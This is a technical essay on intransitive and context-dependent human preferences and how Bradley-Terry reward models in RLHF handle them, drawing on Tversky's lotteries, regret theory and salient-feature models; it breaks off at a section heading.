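# Non-transitive and context-dependent human preferences in preference learning

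## What transitivity means and where preference learning assumes it

Preference learning is a family of methods for inferring what people want from their choices. People repeatedly choose between two options, and a program fits a rule to those choices to predict later ones. Chatbot developers rely on it heavily. They ask people to compare two replies to the same question, then train the chatbot to produce replies like the ones people picked.

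Most preference learning methods assume that a single consistent ranking underlies a person's choices. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, for example, should prefer tea to water. Economists and logicians call this property transitivity. Human choices sometimes seem to violate it, and they also change with the purpose of the choice and the other options available. Researchers disagree about why, and the answer affects what a learning system should do with the data.

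### Preferences, rankings and cycles

A preference relation records how a person compares each pair of options in a set. *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2012) presents it as a long questionnaire in which the person ticks exactly one of three boxes for every pair x and y: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I am indifferent. There is no box for having no opinion, for loving x and hating y, or for "It depends on the circumstances". The format therefore excludes many answers people might want to give, even before anyone checks their answers for consistency.

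A person's preferences are complete if the person can compare any two options. They are transitive if, whenever the person prefers A to B and B to C, the person also prefers A to C (and likewise for "at least as good as"). A cycle is a set of preferences that returns to its start, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A total order is a ranking with no cycles in which any two options are comparable.

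If nobody answers "indifferent", preferences violate transitivity exactly when they contain a cycle. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C must prefer C to A, which completes the cycle. Three options give three pairwise comparisons and eight possible sets of answers. Six of these are rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction.

Transitivity can fail in a milder way when indifference is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who dislikes sweet coffee can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, and so is indifferent between them, but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. This happens because the differences between neighbouring cups are too small to taste, which a preference-learning model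 could account for, but a loop of strict preferences is harder to explain.

Rubinstein tried a version of the questionnaire on students before giving the lecture. It covered all 36 pairs of nine travel packages that varied in city, price, food and lodging. Only 57 of the 458 students gave fully transitive answers, and the median student violated transitivity in 7 of the 84 possible triples. But many of the violations involved two packages that described the same holiday with the features listed in a different order. All the students said they were indifferent between those two, yet a quarter of them violated transitivity when they compared each with a third package. These violations look more like an effect of wording or fatigue than of stable circular preferences.

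### Why a ranking fits into one score per option

A score, or utility function, represents a preference relation if one option scores at least as high as another exactly when the person finds it at least as good. Such a score exists on a finite set of options if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* proves this by setting each option's score to the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself.

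For the drinker above, tea scores 3, coffee 2 and water 1. These counts match the order of the drinker's preferences because the preferences are transitive. If tea is at least as good as coffee, it is also at least as good as everything that coffee matches or beats, so its count cannot be lower than coffee's. If tea is strictly better, its count is higher, because it includes tea itself and coffee's does not. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 100, 7 and 0 would work just as well.

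Now suppose the drinker prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. No set of scores can match these preferences, because tea's score would have to be higher than itself. The counting recipe still returns an answer, but it gives every drink a 2, so a person with three firm preferences looks the same as a person with none.

### When the same question gets different answers

People do not always answer the same question the same way twice, and two people often disagree, so models of choice use probabilities. P(A over B) is the probability that someone choosing between A and B picks A. It may describe one person's repeated choices or the choice of a randomly drawn member of a group. The difference matters because even if every member of a group has a consistent ranking, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A (Condorcet's paradox).

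When choices are probabilistic, transitivity has to be defined in terms of probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity holds if, whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A also beats C at least half the time. Under the same conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, weak transitivity requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time, while strong transitivity requires at least 70%.

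| P(A over C) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Strong stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | met | met |
| 0.55 | met | broken |
| 0.40 | broken | broken |

Only the bottom row contains a cycle, because C beats A there 60% of the time. The middle row can occur without any confusion. Suppose a traveller is evenly torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. Paris with a one-dollar discount beats plain Paris nearly every time, and plain Paris beats Rome half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would then require discounted Paris to beat Rome nearly every time, which is absurd because a dollar should barely change the choice between the two cities. A violation of the strong condition is therefore weak evidence against a consistent ranking, while a violation of the weak condition is much stronger evidence.

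### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

The standard way to train a language model on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the usual recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. Developers start with a language model already trained to follow instructions, collect comparisons, fit scores to them, and train the model to produce higher-scoring responses.

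An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate replies and marks the better one. Annotators can often also grade how strongly they prefer it. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie, and the researchers reduced each answer to a win or loss before training. The form therefore imposes completeness, much as Rubinstein's questionnaire does.

Next, developers fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each reply a single score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and a reply together. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

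P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, so the training loss for each comparison is −log P(chosen reply over rejected reply).

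Finally, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model gives each one a score r, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the objective as the average of r minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's distribution over replies has moved from its starting point. In the best solution, each reply's probability is its original probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. At this stage, human preferences affect the chatbot only through r.

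Developers therefore assume transitivity when they fit the scores, before any reinforcement learning. Giving each reply one number ranks the replies, and no later step can recover a cycle of preferences. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) states that under a single reward, the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A cannot all exceed one half. Dropping the reward model does not by itself remove this assumption. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but Raheja and Pochhi show that its loss comes from substituting the chatbot's own probabilities into the same Bradley-Terry formula.

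The formula assumes much more than transitivity. Score differences add, so the odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 7 to 3 and B beats C at odds of 3 to 2, then A must beat C at odds of 7 to 2, or about 78% of the time. The model guarantees strong stochastic transitivity and also fixes the exact probability. Even the top row of the table, at 80%, differs slightly from this prediction. Data can therefore fit Bradley-Terry badly without containing any cycles.

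A Bradley-Terry model fitted to cyclic preferences still produces an ordinary list of scores, and nothing in the scores indicates the cycle. Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and C over A 60% of the time, with equally many comparisons of each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that here ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. Those averages are 65% for A, 50% for C and 35% for B, so the model ranks A above C and C above B. It predicts that people will choose A over C about 60% of the time, and C over B about 60% of the time, but they actually make each of those choices 40% of the time. The model therefore gets two of the three pairs backwards.

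How often this happens to real reward models is a separate question. Raheja and Pochhi state without qualification that human preferences contain cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, citing a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky among other works. Lambert writes only that measured preferences may fail to be transitive as the setting grows more complex. His caution seems right, because it is much easier to show that a model cannot represent a cycle than to show that people's preferences contain one.

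### Two senses of context

People often say that preferences depend on context, and they can mean two quite different things.

One kind of context is the situation, which includes who is choosing, for what purpose and under what instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. The answer depends on whether the person wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. A preference that changes with the purpose is not inconsistent, and anyone who knew the purpose could rank the two goods in each case. But if a learner pools the answers and discards the purposes, the preferences can appear inconsistent. A reward model receives the prompt, which gives it part of the situation, but it usually has no information about who the annotator was or what that person had in mind.

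The other is the choice set, the options shown together. At a dinner party, a polite guest turns down the last apple in the basket and takes nothing. If the basket had also held an orange, the same guest would have taken the apple. The guest does not want the orange, but its presence means that the apple is no longer the last piece of fruit. The options can also carry information. A visitor who would happily stay for tea may leave in a hurry when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Standard choice theory excludes all this by assuming, as MIT OpenCourseWare states explicitly, that the preference behind a choice does not change with the set of available options.

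The problem can also arise in pairwise comparisons. Every choice set then has exactly two members, but A against B, B against C and C against A are three different choice sets. If a person's judgment of an option depends on what it is compared with, their choices can form a cycle even when their purpose stays the same.

### Three replies and six accounts

Suppose a chatbot writes three replies to the same question, and a person scores each reply on three criteria from 1 to 3, where higher is better.

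| Reply | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Each reply is best on one criterion, middling on another and worst on the remaining one. A person who weights the criteria equally has no reason to favour any of them. A person who counts accuracy double gets totals of 9 for A, 7 for B and 8 for C, and so ranks A first, C second and B last. As long as the weights stay fixed, every reply has one total and the totals cannot form a loop. Any cycle or reversal among these replies has to come from somewhere else, and researchers have proposed six accounts of where:

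- People have a single ranking, and cycles are noise in how they report it.
- People compare options attribute by attribute, so how much a criterion counts depends on which two options they are looking at.
- Each choice follows one of several consistent rankings, held by different people or by one person at different moments, and the cycle appears only when someone combines them.
- Criterion weights change with the situation, so that a person with a sensible ranking for each purpose looks inconsistent once the purposes drop out of the record.
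- Pairwise preferences need no ranking behind them, and a learner should model them directly, as in the general preference model that Huang and colleagues build on, which scores pairs of options and can represent a cycle.
- People often have no settled preference until someone asks, and they form one during the questioning, under the influence of how the question is put.

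## The case for a single ranking plus noise

The simplest explanation of a preference cycle is that somebody made a mistake. On this view, people have one ranking but report it imperfectly because they get tired, misread a reply or struggle to separate two options that are almost equally good. Everyone accepts that people make such errors, so anyone who favors a more complex account has to show that ordinary error could not have produced the cycles.

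### From a ranking to choice probabilities

Random utility models formalize this idea by giving each option a fixed utility and adding a random error to each one. The chooser picks the option with the higher total. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) traces the approach to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. In the version for groups, everyone shares a public utility and each person adds private noise. Most people choose the option with the higher public utility, and the size of that majority depends on the shape of the noise.

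Thurstone assumed normally distributed errors. The Bradley-Terry formula comes from assuming Gumbel errors instead, because the difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had people compare short video clips of an agent's behaviour. Its model also assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, whatever the clips showed. This capped the predicted probability of either choice at 95%, so a single mistake on an obvious pair did not change the scores much.

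One can defend a single ranking plus noise as an approximation without believing that human values are literally numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a complicated process, in which the score stands for whatever the annotators were responding to in the replies they saw. Lambert likewise calls the formula a useful approximation. This version of the case is the hardest to refute because it requires only that one list of scores predict choices well enough, which a few genuine cycles would not contradict.

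### How many cycles noise produces

Suppose a person truly ranks A above B and B above C, and gets each comparison wrong with probability e, independently of the others. There are two ways to produce a cycle:

- The person gets only A against C wrong, which gives A over B, B over C and C over A. The probability is e(1 − e)².
- The person gets both A against B and B against C wrong but A against C right, which gives the opposite cycle. The probability is e²(1 − e).

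The probabilities of the two possible cycles add up to e(1 − e), where e is the error rate. An error rate of 10% produces a cycle 9% of the time, and an error rate of 30% produces one 21% of the time. Pure guessing produces one 25% of the time, because two of the eight equally likely sets of answers are cycles.

Nine options contain 84 triples, so someone with a perfect ranking and a 10% error rate would produce between seven and eight cycles on average. The median student in Rubinstein's travel questionnaire violated transitivity in seven triples. The comparison is loose, since Rubinstein also counted violations that involved indifference, but it shows that a fairly careful person with a perfect ranking can look quite inconsistent.

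The independence assumption and the assumption that every pair is equally hard both matter a lot here. People make more mistakes on close pairs. If they choose A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, Bradley-Terry implies that they choose A over C almost 99% of the time, because the gap between A and C is twice as wide. The chance of a cycle is then 2%, compared with 9% if the rate were 90% for all three pairs.

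It also matters when the noise enters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula by giving each annotator a personal bias for or against each reply. If those biases stay fixed, every annotator has a consistent ranking and never produces a cycle, and all the randomness comes from which annotator answers. The same choice probabilities can therefore arise whether individual annotators never produce cycles or occasionally do.

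Errors can also repeat. When errors are independent, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer cuts a 10% error rate to about 3%, and the cycle rate falls with it. But suppose people's true ranking is A, then B, then C, and they usually miss a flaw in C when they compare it with A, so they get that pair wrong 60% of the time and the other two pairs wrong 10% of the time. Their choices then form a cycle 49% of the time, and taking the majority of repeated answers makes the cycle more frequent. A defender of the single ranking can still call this an error, but it can't be distinguished from a real cyclic preference by the choices alone, so they can't be used to test the noise explanation.

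### Why one score per reply is practical

Someone who doubts that people have a single ranking might still want a model that produces one. A table of win rates for 129 chatbots needs 8,256 numbers, one for each pair, while a ranking by score needs 129. Picking the best of 64 candidate replies takes 64 evaluations with a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 2,016. A finite list of scores also always has a maximum, which gives reinforcement learning a definite target. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when Bradley-Terry holds, the highest-scoring reply is also the Condorcet winner, the reply that a majority prefers to each of the others. In that case, a method built to handle cycles would choose the same reply.

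The data used for reward models are also extremely sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, which had collected 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots. A typical reward-modelling dataset has about half as many comparisons as replies, so each reply appears once. This means no three replies are all compared with one another, and the data could not show a cycle among them even if everyone had one. The reward model has to score each reply by its resemblance to others, which is easier with a simple rule.

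Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested how well a single score per player predicts results compared with more complex models. All eight of their datasets, which included chess, tennis, the card game Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena, departed from Bradley-Terry by more than chance would explain. They then had several systems predict each result from the earlier ones. Elo, the chess rating system, keeps one score per player and adjusts it after every game. Elo2k keeps several numbers per player (four in these tests) and can represent cycles, as can a plain table of win rates for every pair. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.693.

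| Dataset | Elo | Elo2k | Win rate for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Tang and colleagues ran both Elo and the pairwise table on six datasets, and Elo did better on five. They attribute this mostly to sparse data. A flexible model can fit the truth better, but needs many more games to do so. Hearthstone, where the flexible systems did better, had only 27 competitors with more than 4,600 games each.

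This is good evidence that a wrong model can be the better predictor, but weaker evidence about chatbot training. The Arena margin is tiny, and it compares whole chatbots, with results averaged over a huge variety of prompts. Replies to a single prompt could form much stronger cycles. A pairwise neural network can also generalise from similar replies, as a reward model does, so sparse data would reduce its accuracy less than a table's.

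### Does a reward model only need the right order?

Sun and colleagues offer a different defence. Developers use a reward model to find good replies, and any scores that put the replies in the right order will find the same best one. The exact probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula therefore don't matter. The model only has to agree with the annotators' choices often enough, because a model that predicts noisy labels well will usually also match the true order behind them. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a reply won or lost its comparison, then using its output as the score. They report good results from more than 12,000 experimental runs.

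The argument assumes, first, that every reply has a fixed true utility and, second, that annotators do no worse than chance on any pair and get more accurate as the gap in utility widens. It therefore answers the objection that Bradley-Terry gets the probabilities wrong, but not the objection that people's preferences really are cyclic. If they are, there is no true order for the model to preserve. The hidden flaw in C violates the second assumption, since people misjudged that pair more often than not.

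A ranking of replies isn't always enough for training. It is enough when a program generates several replies and keeps the best. But the best solution to the usual RLHF objective, as Raheja and Pochhi write it, weights each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's score, so the size of the scores matters too. If three replies start out equally likely and β is 1, scores of 0, 1 and 2 give the top reply a probability of 67%. Scores of 0, 10 and 20 keep the same order but raise that probability to more than 99.9%.

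### What the formula costs when it is wrong

Odds multiply under Bradley-Terry, so for any loop of options, the product of the odds of each option against the next must be exactly 1. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that scores can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly if and only if every loop meets this condition.

In a balanced cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. The odds multiply to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. Each option wins 90% of the time against one rival and 10% against the other, so it wins half its comparisons overall. The best Bradley-Terry fit matches those totals by giving all three the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair. Its log-loss is 0.693, the same as a coin flip, compared with 0.325 for a model that uses the true probabilities.

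Weaker cycles cost much less:

| Each option beats the next | Bradley-Terry log-loss | Best attainable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 67% of the time | 0.693 | 0.637 | 0.057 |
| 90% of the time | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The practical defence thus depends on real cycles being weak or rare. Neither more data nor a more powerful reward model will recover the loss that cycles cause. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits the excess log-loss into a part from features too coarse to tell different replies apart and a part from preferences that no set of scores can fit. Richer features shrink the first part but can enlarge the second, because a cycle that runs through two replies is hidden when the model treats them as the same. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi preferences and comparisons of chatbot answers,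 the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Bradley-Terry can get the order wrong even when a single ranking exists and the majority agrees with it on every pair. Xing shows how this happens when some differences are easier to notice than others. Suppose A is truly best, then B, then C. B and C have the same layout, so B's advantage stands out and 90% choose B over C. A is a dense technical reply that takes effort to judge, so only 52% choose it over B and only 55% over C. If each pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks options by their average win rate, which is 69% for B and 53.5% for A. The reward model therefore puts B first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others.

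A near-even split can mean that the replies are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that few people notice. Bradley-Terry gives the replies similar scores in both cases. Xing proves that choices alone can't in general separate value from attention. This is a problem for safety, where a subtly misleading reply may be far worse than an honest one.

The ranking also depends on which pairs developers choose to compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when the formula is wrong, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If the developers in the example had rarely compared B with C, A would have ranked first, even with everyone's preferences unchanged.

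### Why reward models might work anyway

Developers have nonetheless used reward models to train many useful chatbots. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on how companies collect data. Because labels are expensive, usually only one person judges each pair, so the recorded win rate is 0% or 100%. They prove that in this case reward modelling ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever the data contain one, even if the other replies form cycles.

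This guarantee is narrow. With one label per pair, the "majority" is a single person, so the theorem concerns the reply that wins in the recorded labels, and that reply may not win among people in general. If a prompt has only two replies, the theorem shows little more than that the model learns to score the chosen one higher. Xiao and colleagues themselves describe the good behaviour as "largely incidental", a by-product of tight budgets.

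One suggested fix, for developers who can afford several labels per pair, is to replace those labels with the majority verdict before training. The reward model then ranks replies by how many others they beat. In the example above, A beats two replies, B beats one and C beats none, so the model ranks them in the right order. The drawback is that a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one.

A balanced cycle still produces three equal scores under this method. Xiao and colleagues regard that as the right result, because the data show no overall preference among the three replies and a chatbot should produce them equally often. This is a reasonable argument for using equal scores to guide the chatbot, even though they predict people's choices no better than chance.

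Three labelers with different consistent rankings can produce a cycle when their labels are pooled, even if none of them has made an error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors applies an implicit rule for combining their preferences. Treating their disagreements as noise around one true ranking leaves that rule unexamined.

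## Weights that depend on the options being compared

A person can produce a preference cycle without making random errors. Suppose someone choosing between two flats compares their rents, commutes and kitchens, and chooses based on the biggest difference. Rent then determines the choice when the rents are very different but hardly matters when they are similar. The weight of each criterion therefore changes from pair to pair, which is enough to create a cycle.

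### Ignoring small differences

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky studied one rule of this kind, the lexicographic semiorder. The chooser first compares the options on the most important criterion and picks the better one if they differ by more than some threshold. Otherwise the chooser treats them as equal on that criterion and moves to the next. For example, an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable might reasonably ignore an IQ gap of 3 points or less and hire the more experienced applicant.

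Tversky designed five lotteries to reveal the cycles that this rule can cause. Each lottery was on a card that showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge.

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
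| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Suppose a person cares most about the chance of winning but ignores differences of 2/24 or less:

- Between a and b, the chances differ by 1/24, so the prize decides and the person picks a.
- Between b and d, the chances differ by 2/24, so the prize decides again and the person picks b.
- Between a and d, the chances differ by 3/24, so the chance of winning decides and the person picks d.

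The person therefore prefers a to b, b to d, and d to a. Five of the ten possible triples form a cycle at this threshold.

The lotteries go further than the thousand cups of coffee, where the drinker was indifferent between neighbouring cups, because a second criterion breaks each near-tie in the same direction. Someone who moves from e to d, then to c, b and a, raises the possible prize by 25 cents at each step but ends up with a lottery worth 37 cents less on average.

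People can easily follow a rule that makes their choices intransitive without noticing. One of Tversky's participants said that he chose the higher prize when the chances of winning were close and the better chance when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. Researchers still disagree about how many people produce intransitive cycles in repeated tests.

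### Adding up the differences

A lexicographic semiorder throws information away, but cycles can also arise when people use all of it. In Tversky's additive difference model, a person prefers x to y if

φ₁(δ₁) + φ₂(δ₂) + … + φₙ(δₙ) > 0

Here δᵢ is x's lead over y on criterion i, which is negative if x is behind. The function φᵢ converts that lead into its effect on the choice. It always increases with the lead, and a deficit counts as much against an option as an equal lead counts for it. If every φ is a straight line, each point on a criterion has a fixed weight, and the model gives the same choices as computing a total for each option and picking the higher one. If a φ is curved, the weight of a point depends on how far apart the two options are on that criterion. The lexicographic semiorder is an extreme case, in which one φ stays at zero up to the threshold and then jumps.

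The three chatbot replies show why curvature matters. On one criterion, each reply scores two points higher than the reply it beats, and on the other two it scores one point lower.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| B minus C | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| C minus A | −1 | −1 | +2 |

If φ is linear and the weights are equal, every row adds up to zero and the replies tie. If φ instead squares each difference and keeps its sign, large differences count disproportionately. Every row then gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The cycle reverses if large differences count less than proportionately. Taking square roots in the same way, for example, gives 1.41 − 1 − 1 = −0.59 in every row, so B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

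Tversky proved exactly when the additive difference model is transitive:

- With one criterion, it always is.
- With two criteria, it is transitive if and only if both have the same φ, apart from a change of units.
- With three or more criteria, it is transitive if and only if every φ is a straight line.

The case of two criteria is simpler because an option's lead on one criterion is weighed only against its deficit on the other. If both criteria have the same φ, the larger difference wins however curved φ is, so the person chooses as if adding up the scores. With three criteria, one large lead can face two small deficits, and the shape of φ determines which side wins. The theorem covers every combination of scores an option could have, so preferences among a particular small set of options may still contain no cycle.

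This result makes transitivity look fragile, because there is no obvious reason why people's reactions to differences should be exactly proportional to the size of those differences. But it applies only if people compare options criterion by criterion. One reason Tversky gave to expect this is that it is easier to see which of two applicants is more intelligent than to combine one applicant's intelligence and emotional stability into a total. Another is that a house buyer can cancel out roughly equal differences in style and location, and then ask only whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

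Tversky suggested that voters are more likely to judge each candidate as a whole when the candidates speak separately, and to compare them issue by issue when a debate takes one issue at a time. If he is right, annotators should be more likely to compare two replies criterion by criterion when they see them side by side than when they rate each one alone.

### Regret and other functions of pairs

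Regret theory applies a similar idea to decisions under uncertainty. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed it in the 1980s. Possible states of the world take the place of criteria. A person compares what the two options would pay in each state, and prefers X to Y if

p₁ψ(x₁, y₁) + p₂ψ(x₂, y₂) + … > 0

where pₖ is the probability of state k, and xₖ and yₖ are the payoffs in that state. The function ψ(x, y) measures how good it feels to get x when the other choice would have paid y, and ψ(y, x) = −ψ(x, y). Regret theorists usually assume that large regrets hurt disproportionately. Formally, if x is better than y and y is better than z, then ψ(x, z) is greater than ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z).

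The scores of the three replies can also serve as dollar payoffs. Suppose three states are equally likely, and A pays $3, $2 and $1 in them, B pays $1, $3 and $2, and C pays $2, $1 and $3. Each averages $2. Picking B over A risks missing out on $2 in one state, while picking A over B risks missing out on only $1 in each of the other two. If ψ squares the differences, the person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory* reports measurements on individuals that support the assumption about large regrets that produces these cycles, but the measurements are not evidence of the cycles themselves.

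All these rules can be written as a skew-symmetric function v(x, y), which is positive when the person prefers x to y and satisfies v(x, y) = −v(y, x). Ordinary scores give the special case v(x, y) = r(x) − r(y). *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (Klimenko, 2015) shows that a pairwise function reduces to a difference of scores exactly when v(x, y) + v(y, z) = v(x, z) for any three options. Disproportionate regret violates this condition.

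One can still rank options by their average margin against a reference group. But Klimenko also proves that if the preferences are intransitive, the order of at least two options depends on the choice of group.

The mathematician Peter Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear utility is a general theory of choice between lotteries, built on functions of this kind. It averages v(x, y) over every pair of a prize x from one lottery and a prize y from the other, weighting each pair by the product of the two prizes' probabilities. If v is a difference of scores, this is expected utility. Unlike regret theory, Fishburn's theory doesn't match up payoffs by state, so it treats the three gambles above, which all offer $1, $2 or $3 with equal probability, as the same lottery and finds no cycle among them. It can still produce cycles among lotteries with different prizes or odds.

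*Learning and Optimizing with an SSB Representation of Intransitive Preferences on Sets* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and Spanjaard, 2024) adapts this approach to bundles of goods. Its example is a child who prefers a bicycle with a bell to a plain bicycle, but is indifferent between a pony and either bicycle. No list of scores fits these preferences, because both bicycles would need the same score as the pony, yet the one with the bell would need a higher score than the plain one.

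One model gives the pony and the bicycle 5 points each and the bell 1 point, and adds an interaction term of −1 when the bell competes with a pony. A bicycle with a bell then beats a plain bicycle by 1 point (6 − 5 = 1) but ties with a pony (6 − 5 − 1 = 0). Other researchers now train neural networks to learn skew-symmetric functions directly from comparisons.

Regret theory treats a cycle as what the person actually prefers, so there is no hidden ranking for a learner to recover. Another view is that people do have an underlying ranking, which pairwise comparison distorts.

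### When the biggest difference decides

Bower and Balzano (2020) take this second view in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*. In their model, each option has known features, and each feature has a fixed weight. Someone who could consider all the options at once would use every feature, and adding up the weighted features gives the true ranking. But people comparing just two options use only the few features that stand out.

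The model assumes that the features that stand out are the t features with the largest variance between the two options. For a pair, the variance on a feature is a quarter of the squared difference, so these are the t features on which the options differ most. The probability of choosing one option over the other is a logistic function of the difference in their scores, counting only those features. If t equals the total number of features, the model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

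Suppose the three criteria have equal weights and only the biggest difference between two options counts. A then beats B on accuracy, B beats C on brevity, and C beats A on warmth, so the preferences form a cycle.

This cycle can occur even when the replies have a true ranking. If A's accuracy rises from 3 to 3.2, its total becomes 6.2 while the other two stay at 6, so A is the best reply overall. But C leads A by 2 on warmth and trails by only 1.2 on accuracy, so people still decide by warmth and favor C. If one point is worth one unit in the logistic formula, they choose C over A 88% of the time, although someone who used all three criteria would choose A 55% of the time. A would beat C only if its accuracy rose above 4.

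If developers compare each pair of replies equally often, the average win rates are 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would give the replies nearly equal scores. The salient-feature model can explain the same data with strong pairwise preferences and a definite ranking.

In the case of the hidden flaw in C, choices alone could not show whether people were making an error. Bower and Balzano's model also uses the options' features, which let it predict which pairs people will misjudge. This does not prove that those choices are mistakes, because the model assumes that the ranking based on all the features is the true one. Someone who thinks that context is part of what people value could reject that assumption.

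The model is easy to fit because the features and the selection rule are known in advance. The program sets the differences on the ignored features to zero in each comparison, then runs ordinary logistic regression. The loss is convex, which is unusual for a model that allows cycles, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

Bower and Balzano prove that enough data will recover the weights if and only if the differences that remain after this step span the feature space. For example, no amount of data can recover the weight of a feature that never stands out in any pair. With d features and favourable conditions, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly as d log d. If only one feature decides each comparison, it grows as d² log d, because each answer gives information about only one weight. Accurate weights also give an accurate ranking, except for options whose true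 totals are very close.

Bower and Balzano tested the model on judgments about how compact US legislative districts are. The researchers who collected the data had found that people mostly agreed when they ranked many districts together, but that their pairwise comparisons were very noisy. Bower and Balzano trained several models on 5,150 comparisons of 94 pairs and checked the models' rankings against people's rankings in seven test sets. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The salient-feature model averaged 0.35 over the seven sets, and Bradley-Terry with the same features averaged 0.21.

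About half of this gain over Bradley-Terry did not require any context effects. A neural network that gives each district a single score, but lets that score depend on the features in a more complicated way, reached 0.28.

The data also contained no cycles. Of the 48 triples that could be checked, 17 violated strong stochastic transitivity, but none violated weak stochastic transitivity. In one triple, everyone chose A over B, 67% chose B over C, and only 70% chose A over C. The 20 pairs that appeared in both kinds of task are better evidence for the theory. In four of them, most people picked one district in the direct comparison but usually ranked the other higher in a larger set. A fixed ranking with independent noise does not naturally explain these reversals, although chance might account for some of them, given so few pairs.

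However, Bower and Balzano's model did only about as well as Bradley-Terry at predicting which of two shoes people would call more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) later tested it on four sets of human choices, including the district data, and found that it predicted unseen choices no better than Bradley-Terry. People may well focus on salient differences, but picking the t largest seems too crude a description of how they do it.

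### Adding a third option

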